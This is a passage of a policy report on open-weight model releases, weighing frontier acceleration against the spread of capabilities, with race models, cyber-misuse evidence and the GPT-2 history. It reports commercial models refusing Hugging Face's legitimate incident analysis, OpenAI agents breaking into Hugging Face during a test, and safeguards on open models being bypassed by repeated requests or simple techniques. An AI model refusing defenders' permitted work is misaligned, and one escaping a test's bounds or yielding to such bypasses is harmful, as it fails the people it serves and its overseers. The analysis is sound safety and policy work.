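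A developer can also release weights and methods separately. DeepSeek could have published its technical reports without the weights, or the reverse. In the invented timeline, the month of acceleration came from a training method that the month-9 developer could have published without releasing its weights. When a company releases both, the weights contribute only what others could not have learned from the written description.

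### Research that needs the weights

Outside researchers can also use a published model to find methods its developer never thought of. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 250 papers that used open models in ways that required the weights, and over 130 that used closed models. Five of the eight kinds of use it identified were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model, combining it with another and continuing its pre-training on new material. Some closed services allowed fine-tuning or limited study of a model's internal workings, but researchers who used closed models did almost nothing except send prompts and study the answers.

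This kind of research is now common. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models as research instruments or studied them. Among papers that used only one family of models, the share using an open-weight family reached 44% in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 22%.

Some of this work is close to what the leading laboratories do. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), which covers research on large general-purpose models, found that Meta's open-weight LLaMA models were the most widely used and that 47.4% of the papers it covered concentrated on developing algorithms.

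The number of papers overstates what any one release adds, because when a better open-weight model appears, many researchers switch to it from an older one. Dunivin found that Llama's share of the single-family papers fell from 12% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, while Qwen's rose. An older model may be almost as good for testing a new compression technique, but a stronger one matters more for studying behaviour that weaker models don't show, such as working through long tasks with tools.

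None of these three studies measured whether leading developers used the results. A university group can rarely test its idea in a training run as large as a leading developer's, but the leading developer can. The leader may therefore benefit most from a discovery that someone else made with open weights. So the effect on the frontier is probably positive, but nobody has a good estimate of its size.

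### Competition and the reward for upgrading

In July 2026, a group of American technology companies argued in NVIDIA's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* that open weights create competition, which spurs innovation and lowers costs. Anthropic agreed that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses, but rejected other claims in the letter. NVIDIA sells chips to developers of both open and closed models, and Anthropic sells closed models, so both companies have a commercial interest in the question.

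There is good evidence that open-weight models put pressure on prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that closed competitors made measurable price cuts after each major open release. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of mid-range closed models fell suddenly, with no matching drop for open-weight models, and treats this as a hint of competition. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that the share of open models changes with their relative price and capability. But lower prices do not make models more capable, and they leave closed developers with less money for research.

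A simple model from 2024 shows how a free competitor can reduce the incentive to build something better. Let f(x) be the value per day, to one customer, of a model that cost x to train. The best open model cost x, and a single closed company owns a better one that cost y. A customer will pay the company at most the difference between them, f(y) − f(x). With n identical customers over m days, the company earns:

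Revenue = nm[f(y) − f(x)]

Suppose the company is considering an upgrade to a model that costs z. Its revenue would rise to nm[f(z) − f(x)], a gain of nm[f(z) − f(y)]. The open model's term, f(x), cancels because the open model lowers the company's revenue by the same amount with or without the upgrade. The open model therefore has no effect on the decision.

Now let a new open model, which cost x′ and is better than the company's current model but worse than its planned one, arrive after k days. A company that doesn't upgrade earns nk[f(y) − f(x)] before that date and nothing afterwards. A company that upgrades immediately earns nk[f(z) − f(x)] before it and n(m − k)[f(z) − f(x′)] afterwards. The gain from upgrading is now:

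Gain = nk[f(z) − f(y)] + n(m − k)[f(z) − f(x′)]

This is smaller than the original gain by n(m − k)[f(x′) − f(y)]. For example, suppose the old open model is worth 4 a day to a single customer, the current closed model 6, the new open model 7 and the planned closed model 9. The company looks 100 days ahead, and the new open model arrives on day 20. The table also shows what happens if the new open model is worth only 5, so that it trails the company's current one.

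| | No new open model | New open model worth 7 | New open model worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue without the upgrade | 200 | 40 | 120 |
| Revenue with the upgrade | 500 | 260 | 420 |
| Gain from upgrading | 300 | 220 | 300 |

Releasing the model worth 7 cuts the gain from 300 to 220. If the upgrade costs 250, the company would go ahead only if the model were not released, so in this case the open release weakens the incentive to race.

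The model worth 5 leaves the gain at 300. This case is more relevant to the leading developers, because open-weight models usually trail their current products. The weaker incentive applies to companies whose best model is worse than the new free one. The free model still reduces a leader's revenue, from 500 to 420 if the leader upgrades, and this could slow the leader down if it relies on revenue to pay for research.

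### Replies to the model

But customers may not respond so smoothly. Suppose they pay for a closed model only when it is worth at least 2 more than the free one, because paying for a service is a nuisance. If the open model is worth 5, the company then earns nothing from day 20 unless it upgrades. It earns 40 without the upgrade and 420 with it, so the gain from upgrading rises from 300 to 380. An open model worth 7 still reduces the gain to 220. A free model slightly behind the leader can therefore speed the leader up, while one that has overtaken the leader's current product slows it down.

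*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the text on OpenRouter. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (small chunks of text), compared with $0.23 for open models, which reached about 90% of their performance. Customers were evidently paying for more than the difference in ability, perhaps for reliability or to avoid the trouble of switching. A company selling a closed model that customers prefer for such reasons loses less to a free competitor than the 2024 model implies, and has less need to upgrade in response.

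Open weights also make it cheaper to catch up, because a company can study the published model, reuse its design or train on its outputs. In the example, the release reduced the gain from upgrading by 80. If it also cuts the cost of the upgrade by more than 80, the company has more incentive to build its planned model than it did before the release. A company that is already ahead will seldom save that much, but one that is behind might.

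Governments may care more about having a lead than about revenue. A government that wants a model worth 2 more than the best one its rivals can download needs one worth 6 before the release and 9 afterwards. A government that had given up on catching up might change its mind once its researchers could start from a nearly leading model. Replies to the 2024 model used China as an example of this. Open weights could therefore reduce the commercial incentive to race while increasing the strategic one. No one has been able to measure either effect, because each has been too small or too hard to separate from everything else.

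Founders of AI companies might also respond slowly to worse prospects, since they tend to be unusually confident of success. They might keep spending for years on a race that, according to the 2024 model, they should leave.

### Innovating to escape a rival

A company's incentive to innovate depends on the difference between its profits before and after it improves its product. Competition strengthens this incentive if it reduces profits from the existing product by more than it reduces profits from the improved one, as in the simple case of the customers who suddenly stop paying.

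Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. Competition encourages companies with similar technology to innovate, because whichever pulls ahead escapes the pressure on its profits, but it discourages companies that are far behind, because catching up earns them less. The theory also predicts a steeper rise and fall in industries where companies are closer in technology. An earlier version of the paper tested these predictions on British companies' US patents and found a good match.

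Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models tied at the top of Epoch AI's index in October, already have a strong reason to try to pull ahead of each other, and a free model several months behind may add little pressure. If competition is already past the top of the curve, more pressure would reduce innovation. Nobody has measured where the AI industry sits on the curve, and patents by British companies are weak, indirect evidence of its position.

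A rival's launch soon after an open-weight release can look like acceleration even when the release did not speed up development. A few days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index. Taboga mentions speculation that American laboratories hold trained models in reserve to respond to such releases, but notes that no public evidence confirms it. Anthropic could not have trained a model like Opus 5 in a few days. If Kimi K3 did bring the launch forward, it gave customers earlier access and advanced the public frontier, but it did not change F for the abilities of Opus 5.

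### Who publishes, and how many race

The companies most likely to publish weights are also those least able to help the leaders by doing so. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, show why in a game between AI developers. Developer i starts from a position dᵢ and chooses whether to open its model (aᵢ = 1) or keep it closed (aᵢ = 0). Opening adds δᵢ to its own progress, through outside contributions and easier recruitment, and adds Δᵢⱼ to the progress of each rival j. Its final position is:

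μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

The sum runs over all the other developers. Each developer's payoff is its lead over its strongest rival, μᵢ − max μⱼ, so it opens its model only if it gains at least as much from doing so as that rival does.

Suppose the leader's capability is 10 and a follower's is 7. If the follower opens its model, it gains 1 and the leader gains 0.5. The gap shrinks from 3 to 2.5, so the follower publishes, and the frontier advances from 10 to 10.5. If the leader opened its own model, it might gain 1 while the follower gained 2. That would shrink its lead by a third, so it stays closed. This matches recent years, when followers have usually published weights and leaders have usually sold access.

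In this game, openness accelerates the frontier whenever Δᵢⱼ is positive for the leader. That is an assumption, not a finding, and Mladenovic and colleagues expect a weak developer's publication to have little effect on the leaders. The game also holds each developer's own research effort fixed, so it leaves out the 2024 model's subject, whether free competition makes companies invest less.

Open weights could also affect how many companies are in the race. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, summarised by UChicago Harris (2026), each additional company leads the others to shift resources from safety to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar result by modelling the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 27.7 months with two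 competing laboratories, 18 with three and 14.6 with four or five. These figures are illustrative, because Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the period would last 18 months with three laboratories.

A small amount of openness and complete openness have opposite effects in Gan's model. Each laboratory wants to arrive first, but faster research raises the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. A racing laboratory slows down by another month only if this reduces the total hazard by at least:

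Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps in winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With Gan's values of N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.083. If every laboratory publishes all its findings immediately, none can get ahead, and each one's research affects both the shared frontier and the shared hazard. The threshold then falls to r, or 0.0025, and the laboratories take 69 months, as long as they would if they had agreed on a common pace.

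A trailing open-weight release is far from that ideal. Gan notes that publication delays give a laboratory a head start, that private research restores the reason to race, and that published findings also reach foreign competitors. Releasing one follower's weights doesn't reveal the leaders' secrets, so the leaders still have a prize to race for. If the weights help another company join them at the frontier, Gan's model predicts a faster race. Bostrom likewise thought that one developer's decision to publish was more likely to speed progress than a general rule of publishing was.

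### Investment

When a cheap, capable open-weight model is released, investors may conclude that expensive computing is less necessary, or that AI will be useful to more people. They may also doubt that companies selling similar models will earn back their training costs. Share prices give a rough idea of which of these views investors hold.

Taboga compared how share prices moved after two Chinese releases. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January 2025, after the release of DeepSeek R1, which had low reported costs. After the release of Kimi K3, which cost customers roughly as much as other leading models, Nvidia's shares fell 4.6% between 15 and 17 July 2026, while those of the Chinese developers Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and MiniMax fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Investors seem to have expected R1 to hurt chip suppliers and Kimi K3 to hurt companies that sell comparable models. The releases were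 not the only cause of these falls, since both periods included company earnings reports and the second also overlapped with renewed conflict between the United States and Iran.

Spending on chips rose. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Use of closed models grew too. On OpenRouter, weekly use of those from the four leading American laboratories rose from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026, although their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%. The market grew much larger over that period, and open-weight models' share of it increased. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and most Claude users, for example, use Claude elsewhere.

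Epoch AI gives two reasons why cheaper training might increase spending. The same budget buys a better model, which makes the largest training runs more attractive. Lower costs also let customers buy more AI services, especially where these can replace human work. Spending on computing for AI has grown more than a thousandfold while training methods have become steadily more efficient. The argument would fail if customers came to have all the AI they wanted.

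But these reasons are about efficiency, which can improve without anyone publishing weights. If a closed company had announced the same savings as DeepSeek, investors would have had the same reason to reconsider how much computing AI needs. Publishing the weights adds competition and gives outsiders evidence they can check. Rising investment after R1 therefore shows that an open-weight release doesn't necessarily deprive the leading companies of funding, but it doesn't show that the release brought them more.

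### When the spreading capability is AI research

Diffusion can cause acceleration when the capability that spreads is AI research itself. Hospitals that gain access to a medical model will use it to treat patients, which doesn't advance the frontier, but developers who gain access to a model skilled at AI research may discover how to build a better one. In this report's notation, an earlier A(g) for research ability can bring forward F for the next capability.

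An open-weight model that trails the frontier can speed it up only if a group uses the model to do research it could not otherwise have done, and the results reach the frontier. The results can reach it if the group publishes them, if a leader hires the group's researchers, or if the group overtakes the leaders. More users alone are not enough. A thousand companies that use the same model to repeat experiments Anthropic has already finished internally would add nothing to F.

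The leaders are already using their own models this way. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the resulting gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to grow within a few years. That assessment now looks cautious, because by August Anthropic's staff were relying heavily on the unreleased Model 2. Epoch AI also warned that such gains could widen the leaders' advantage even if the gap in computing power stayed the same, because the leaders can run more copies of the best models.

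Outsiders mostly lack the computing power to keep up. Using an AI to do AI research takes computing power both to run the AI and to test its ideas. Epoch AI found that experiments use most of AI laboratories' computing budgets, and that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even a successful open-weight developer can run short of computing power. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model.

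Gan uses a formula that shows how much this could matter:

Pace of progress = φ(F) × (computing power used for research)^ε

In this formula, F is the level of capability reached (elsewhere it is a date), and φ(F) is how productive research is with AI at that level. Gan assumes that ε is 0.5, so four times the computing power doubles the pace of progress. A group with a tenth of the leader's computing power and an equally good model would then progress at about 32% of the leader's pace, since the square root of 0.1 is about 0.32. If the group uses a trailing open-weight model instead, φ is lower and its progress is slower still.

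Even if the group shared all its work with the leader and duplicated none of it, their combined computing power would be only 1.1 times the leader's. The pace would rise by about 5%, saving roughly two and a half weeks in a year of otherwise steady progress. This is close to a best case for the formula, because a real group would keep some of its findings private and repeat some of the leader's. But the formula treats all research as dependent on computing power. A purely theoretical idea might need very little of it, and a single important one could raise the pace by more than any of these percentages.

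Outsiders who can buy access to a leading closed model already have a better research assistant than the trailing open one. Open weights matter most to groups that closed developers refuse to serve and to researchers who need to modify the model. They would matter more if leading developers stopped selling their strongest research models, because the best open model might then be the best one available to outsiders.

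An open-weight release would speed up the frontier most if it reached an organisation with plenty of computing power but no good model of its own. A government or a large cloud company could run thousands of copies on machines it already owns, without spending years on training. If the model could do AI research well, its release could add a serious new competitor to the AI race. But few such organisations exist, and those that do can often buy or build their own model, so the release would only save them time.

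## Who gains a capability they could not already get?

An open-weight release gives a new capability only to people who had no substitute and can run the model. Opportunistic misusers probably gain the most, because they lack the money and contacts to get the capability another way. Defenders may gain more than well-resourced adversaries, but that depends on how soon each group would have found a comparable model without the release, which nobody has measured.

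Download counts are a poor guide to who gains a new capability. *Beyond the Binary* treats them as a sign of how quickly models spread, noting that in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were general-purpose models less than a year old. But one download may serve a single student or a hosting company's thousands of customers, and many of those people already had access to something as good.

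Usage figures have the same weakness. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in August 2026 as the developer receiving the most requests on OpenRouter. Everyone who sent those requests could have picked a closed model on the same site, though usually at a higher price.

In Mozilla's survey of developers, run with the research firm SlashData, half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. For the half who used both, a new open-weight model might be cheaper or easier to modify, but it would rarely give them a new capability. Many of the 29% who used only open models could presumably have paid for a closed one.

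### Four groups of recipients

Well-resourced adversaries, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminal groups, can steal weights, distil a commercial model or buy access through intermediaries. Opportunistic misusers have little money or skill and will misuse a model only if it is cheap and easy to get. Ordinary defenders include volunteers who maintain open-source software, hospital IT departments and small security firms. Researchers and other firms mostly want a model for work unrelated to attack or defence.

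These groups are broad, and two adversaries with the same budget may gain very different amounts. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing potential misusers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. For example, a language model can help a well-equipped group that lacks the biological knowledge to make a weapon, but it cannot give a trained biologist a laboratory. Zhang argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about these attributes unstated when they test for misuse.

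### How much a release adds to each group

In Commey's model, λ is the yearly rate at which a group finds a substitute, so the probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights gives the group the capability immediately, which adds this much to its expected capability at time t:

Added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to that group. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates for adversaries and defenders, and a rate close to zero for opportunistic misusers, who have hardly any other way to get the capability. It assumes the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1).

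| Group | λ per year | Added after six months | Added after one year | Added after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced adversaries | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunistic misusers | near 0 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

Without the release, well-resourced adversaries would have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, and defenders would have a 50% chance. The release therefore raises the adversaries' chance of having the capability by only 39 percentage points. On these numbers, withholding the model delays opportunistic misusers most.

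These rates are assumptions. If adversaries instead found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, the release would add 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders after a year. The result also depends on usefulness, q, which Commey's baseline sets at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With the earlier rates, these values narrow the one-year gap to 0.43 for adversaries against 0.47 for defenders. Adversaries then gain more than defenders over any period shorter than about seven months.

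A model's usefulness also depends on how reliably it works. AsiaOne reported that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Both attackers and defenders would have to work around that.

Even accurate figures for all three groups would not show whether a release does more good than harm, because the groups differ in size and a given amount of capability may help attackers do more damage than it helps defenders prevent. Commey therefore weights each group's gain by the harm or protection it is likely to produce.

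In a wider version of the model, Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the AI model behind a controlled service was the best policy in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those in the highest. How fast adversaries found substitutes mattered less, with the share falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but they suggest that the number of casual misusers deserves at least as much attention as how fast foreign intelligence agencies find substitutes.

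### When the substitute is another open-weight model

In Commey's model, each group searches for a substitute independently. In practice, the most likely substitute is another developer's open-weight model, which becomes available to every group at once, including opportunistic misusers. The rate at which these misusers find a substitute is near zero only if no other developer is about to release one.

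Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 68 days before Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) noted that early benchmark results suggested Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better at hacking. If so, and if Moonshot would have published regardless, withholding GLM-5.3 would have delayed opportunistic misusers by only 68 days. Commey's rates imply that even the groups with other routes would wait more than a year on average.

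This argument holds for a single release but fails if every developer relies on it. Each might correctly conclude that releasing its own weights would give people access only a couple of months sooner, because a competitor is about to publish. If they all withheld their weights, people without other routes could wait much longer. Each release can therefore have a small effect even if open-weight publishing as a whole has a large one.

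### Hardware, prices and skill

Commey's basic calculation also assumes that every group can use a model on the day its weights appear. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. At the price Solaiman and colleagues gave for Nvidia's H100, 64 chips would cost about $1.6 million. A small hospital or a lone criminal could download the weights and still be unable to run them.

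Smaller models need much less hardware. OpenAI designed the larger of its two 2025 gpt-oss models to run on a single accelerator with 80 GB of memory. It designed the smaller one to need only 16 GB, which some home computers have. But small models are less capable. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below it.

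In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Someone who will only use their own computer therefore waits longer than the usual open-weight lag, and usually gets a smaller model than the one that got the press coverage.

Most people can avoid the wait by paying a hosting company, which often charges much less than closed developers do. AISI compared the costs in its cyber tests at the developers' advertised prices:

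| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One long attempt at attacking a simulated network (100 million tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

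For the price of one long attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But more attempts don't fully make up for less ability, and V4-Pro didn't get as far through the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model from seven months earlier. Mozilla records that in August, after AISI's tests, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Even if the whole bill rose by the larger factor, a long attempt would cost about $5.50.

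Low prices help network attackers and defenders who were short of money, but a model is only part of what they need. An attacker also has to choose a target, get in and avoid detection. A defender has to check that a proposed fix works and then get it installed on every affected machine, and Commey points out that a patch produced by AI may never ship.

Technical skill is a common barrier as well. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of developers named infrastructure or computing costs as an obstacle to using open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% the difficulty of deployment or hosting. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Open models reached production (use in a live product) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. A school or small charity without software developers would presumably find open models even harder to use.

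### How well safeguards hold

Developers train models to refuse some harmful requests. Published weights usually include this training, but according to AISI, anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI had little need to do so in its own tests, because the open-weight models seldom refused. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, mainly those that involved reverse engineering software, and AISI got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

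Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. This comparison comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, but it fits AISI's experience with other open-weight models.

Weak safeguards may still put off some casual misusers. Commey's illustrative baseline assumes that they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's usefulness to defenders by 13%, and that well-resourced adversaries remove them. The bypass rates for GLM-5.3 show how often people who know a technique and try it succeed. They don't show how many people would give up after the first refusal, so they don't directly test the 62% assumption. Even people who would give up can get what they wanted if other users share a modified copy without the refusals.

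People can also remove safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes weakened its safety training, and standard tests often missed the change. A firm that fine-tunes a model for customer service may therefore end up with one that refuses less often than the original.

### What attackers could do with GLM-5.3

Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Attackers can study the fix to work out what was wrong, then attack people who still have the old version. Doing this quickly used to require expertise or access to a restricted AI model. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 let someone with neither do it quickly.

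The experiment imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and the model was given only information that was public at the time. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. If a user visited a malicious web page, the attacker could read files on the user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the quickest took 12 hours. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser failed after the team spent around $100,000, though better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

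The $1,000 covers only the last stage of the work. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox altogether, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. A first attacker would have to repeat some of that preparation, which rules out most people with little money or skill. A moderately successful criminal group could still manage it, and anyone it shared its tools with could attack for closer to $1,000.

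Before GLM-5.3, Claude Mythos Preview had already built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, but Anthropic had restricted access to that model. GLM-5.3 therefore did not change F for this ability, but it brought A(g) forward for people outside the organisations Anthropic had chosen. It is less clear by how much, because Anthropic's public models could also build some attacks when Anthropic switched their safeguards off.

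Defenders benefited from the experiment too. The attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second, previously unknown flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The researchers recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and getting them to users faster. They don't say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

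### Evidence of real misuse

A successful experiment shows what attackers could do, but there is little evidence that they have done it with open weights. The best-known earlier allegation is that people used Meta's Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. *Beyond the Binary* cites the case to show how hard such licences are to enforce. A military is also the kind of recipient most likely to have alternatives, so even a confirmed case would not show that it gained much.

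AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in early autumn 2026 that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. He also wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as open weights in April. This was before a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", and a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier view but admitted he was nervous about it.

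October's events are inconclusive. A rise in disclosed vulnerabilities shows that people are finding more flaws, but not whether attackers or defenders found them first, or which models they used. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws before GLM-5.3 existed, and criminals regularly robbed cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them. Lambert adds that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, a criminal would still need to get victims to visit the malicious page.

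The lack of confirmed large-scale harm is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, such as the claim that Mythos in criminal hands would be a disaster. It is weaker evidence about smaller crimes, because victims rarely learn what tools an attacker used, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with the model's developer.

### When closed services refuse defenders

The clearest case of a defender gaining from open weights came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents running an internal security test broke into Hugging Face. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, they first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands.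 Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

Hugging Face already used closed AI services, so a count of who had access to AI would have suggested it had nothing to gain from Z.ai's release. Those services failed only for this particular job. The case does not show that the release was essential, because other open-weight models were available and nobody has tested whether they would have done the work as well. Nobody has measured how often commercial models refuse requests of this kind, either. The attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI had never released.

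Defenders could also get this help without anyone publishing weights. Commey suggests that developers could give vetted organisations a private copy of a model for emergencies. A closed service could also have an emergency mode that lifts its restrictions for identified responders and records what they do for later review. Either would help a large organisation that has planned ahead, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software is less likely to have been approved for access.

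### What researchers and other firms gain

Firms often gain lower costs and more control. Meta, which had a commercial interest in promoting Llama, reported that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own infrastructure for about half the cost of using GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. A company with its own copy can keep customers' data on its premises and does not have to worry that the supplier will change or discontinue the model. Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later on the same version.

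These benefits matter, but most of them don't give anyone a capability they lacked. One exception is a hospital whose rules forbid sending patient records to an outside service, because it can't use a closed model on those records, however good the model is. Another is farmers in East Africa who, according to Mozilla, diagnose diseased cassava plants by pointing a phone at a leaf, using a model small enough to work without a signal. They can't reach an online service there, so a modest model on the phone helps them more than a far better one online.

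### Access that developers can withdraw

A developer keeps control of a closed model, so it can correct its mistakes about who will gain capabilities from it. Z.ai briefly had this option with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, while letting selected security partners use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once the weights were public, Z.ai could still ban customers from its own service, but those customers could download the model or use another host.

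Companies that host open-weight models can also monitor their customers, but in practice they may not stop much misuse. None of the providers that Ament and colleagues used, including Z.ai, blocked the Firefox experiments. The team had described the work as a security exercise, but says its actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's.

Users can also get around the controls on closed services. A banned customer can open another account or buy access through an intermediary, and users sometimes defeat the safeguards. Well-resourced adversaries are best placed to do this, so withdrawing access works mainly against opportunistic misusers. Commey's formula suggests that this group gains most from a release.

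Published weights can also become more useful after release, as people fine-tune them, connect them to better tools and learn which prompts work. This can raise q for every group long after the developer has finished its tests. If a developer notices its model becoming more dangerous, it can restrict access if the model is closed, but can only warn people if it has published the weights.

### Removing one ability before release

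Because users can remove refusals, a developer may prefer to publish a model that never learned the dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to company figures in The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), filtering reduced the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor scored 33%.

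The filter therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model (9.5 points out of 57.5). Much of the rest probably came from general programming skill, since someone who can find and fix a bug knows a lot about how to exploit it. A filter that also removed this skill would make the model worse at programming, which is what most customers want it for. Dangerous knowledge may be easier to separate from useful skills in fields such as biology, if it is more specialised there.

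Axios reported that Z.ai deliberately let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. Developers can also limit a skill by leaving out this kind of practice. Unlike filtering training data, this does not require them to identify every harmful document in a huge collection of text.

Restoring a missing skill is harder than removing a refusal, because someone has to find suitable training material and pay for more training. This hinders an opportunistic misuser much more than an intelligence agency. Moonshot's figures don't show how much training would bring the score back to 90.5%. Filtering also takes the skill away from defenders, who may have less money than the agency to restore it.

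The benefit of filtering a model, like the harm of releasing one, depends on what other models people can already get. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, anyone who wanted a model for hacking could already download GLM-5.3. The filter could therefore deny them only what an unfiltered Kimi would have done better than GLM-5.3.

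## Which effect was larger after GPT-2, GPT-3, Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek-R1?

Spreading existing capabilities was clearly the larger effect of Stable Diffusion, and probably of DeepSeek-R1. Releasing the full GPT-2 weights had little effect of either kind, because two students had already published a copy. GPT-3 is the only one of the four that seems to have advanced the frontier by months. It did so through a published paper, since OpenAI never released the weights.

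The same four questions apply to each release: whether the capability already existed, how soon a substitute would have appeared, who gained access, and whether the frontier then advanced sooner than it otherwise would have.

### GPT-2: the students who published first

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI at first released only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November, and studied the risks between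 releases.

The full GPT-2 model existed by February, so releasing its weights later could change only when other people got it. OpenAI held the weights back for nine months, but by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated the model. It knew of no public release of a full-size copy. A student in Munich had planned to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

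Two master's students at Brown University went ahead later that month, although they had no experience of language modelling. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they did it. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, so the students collected a similar set. They adapted the code of GROVER, a model that other researchers had built to study fake news, and changed few of its settings. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most test sets their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. When OpenAI published the original more than two months later, people who were satisfied with the copy gained nothing from it.

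The students could not have made their copy without OpenAI's paper, and they made it because OpenAI was withholding the largest model. If OpenAI had kept the whole project secret, a public equivalent would probably have come later. The release decision can therefore affect when a substitute appears. Commey's model omits this because it assumes each group has a fixed chance of finding a substitute every year.

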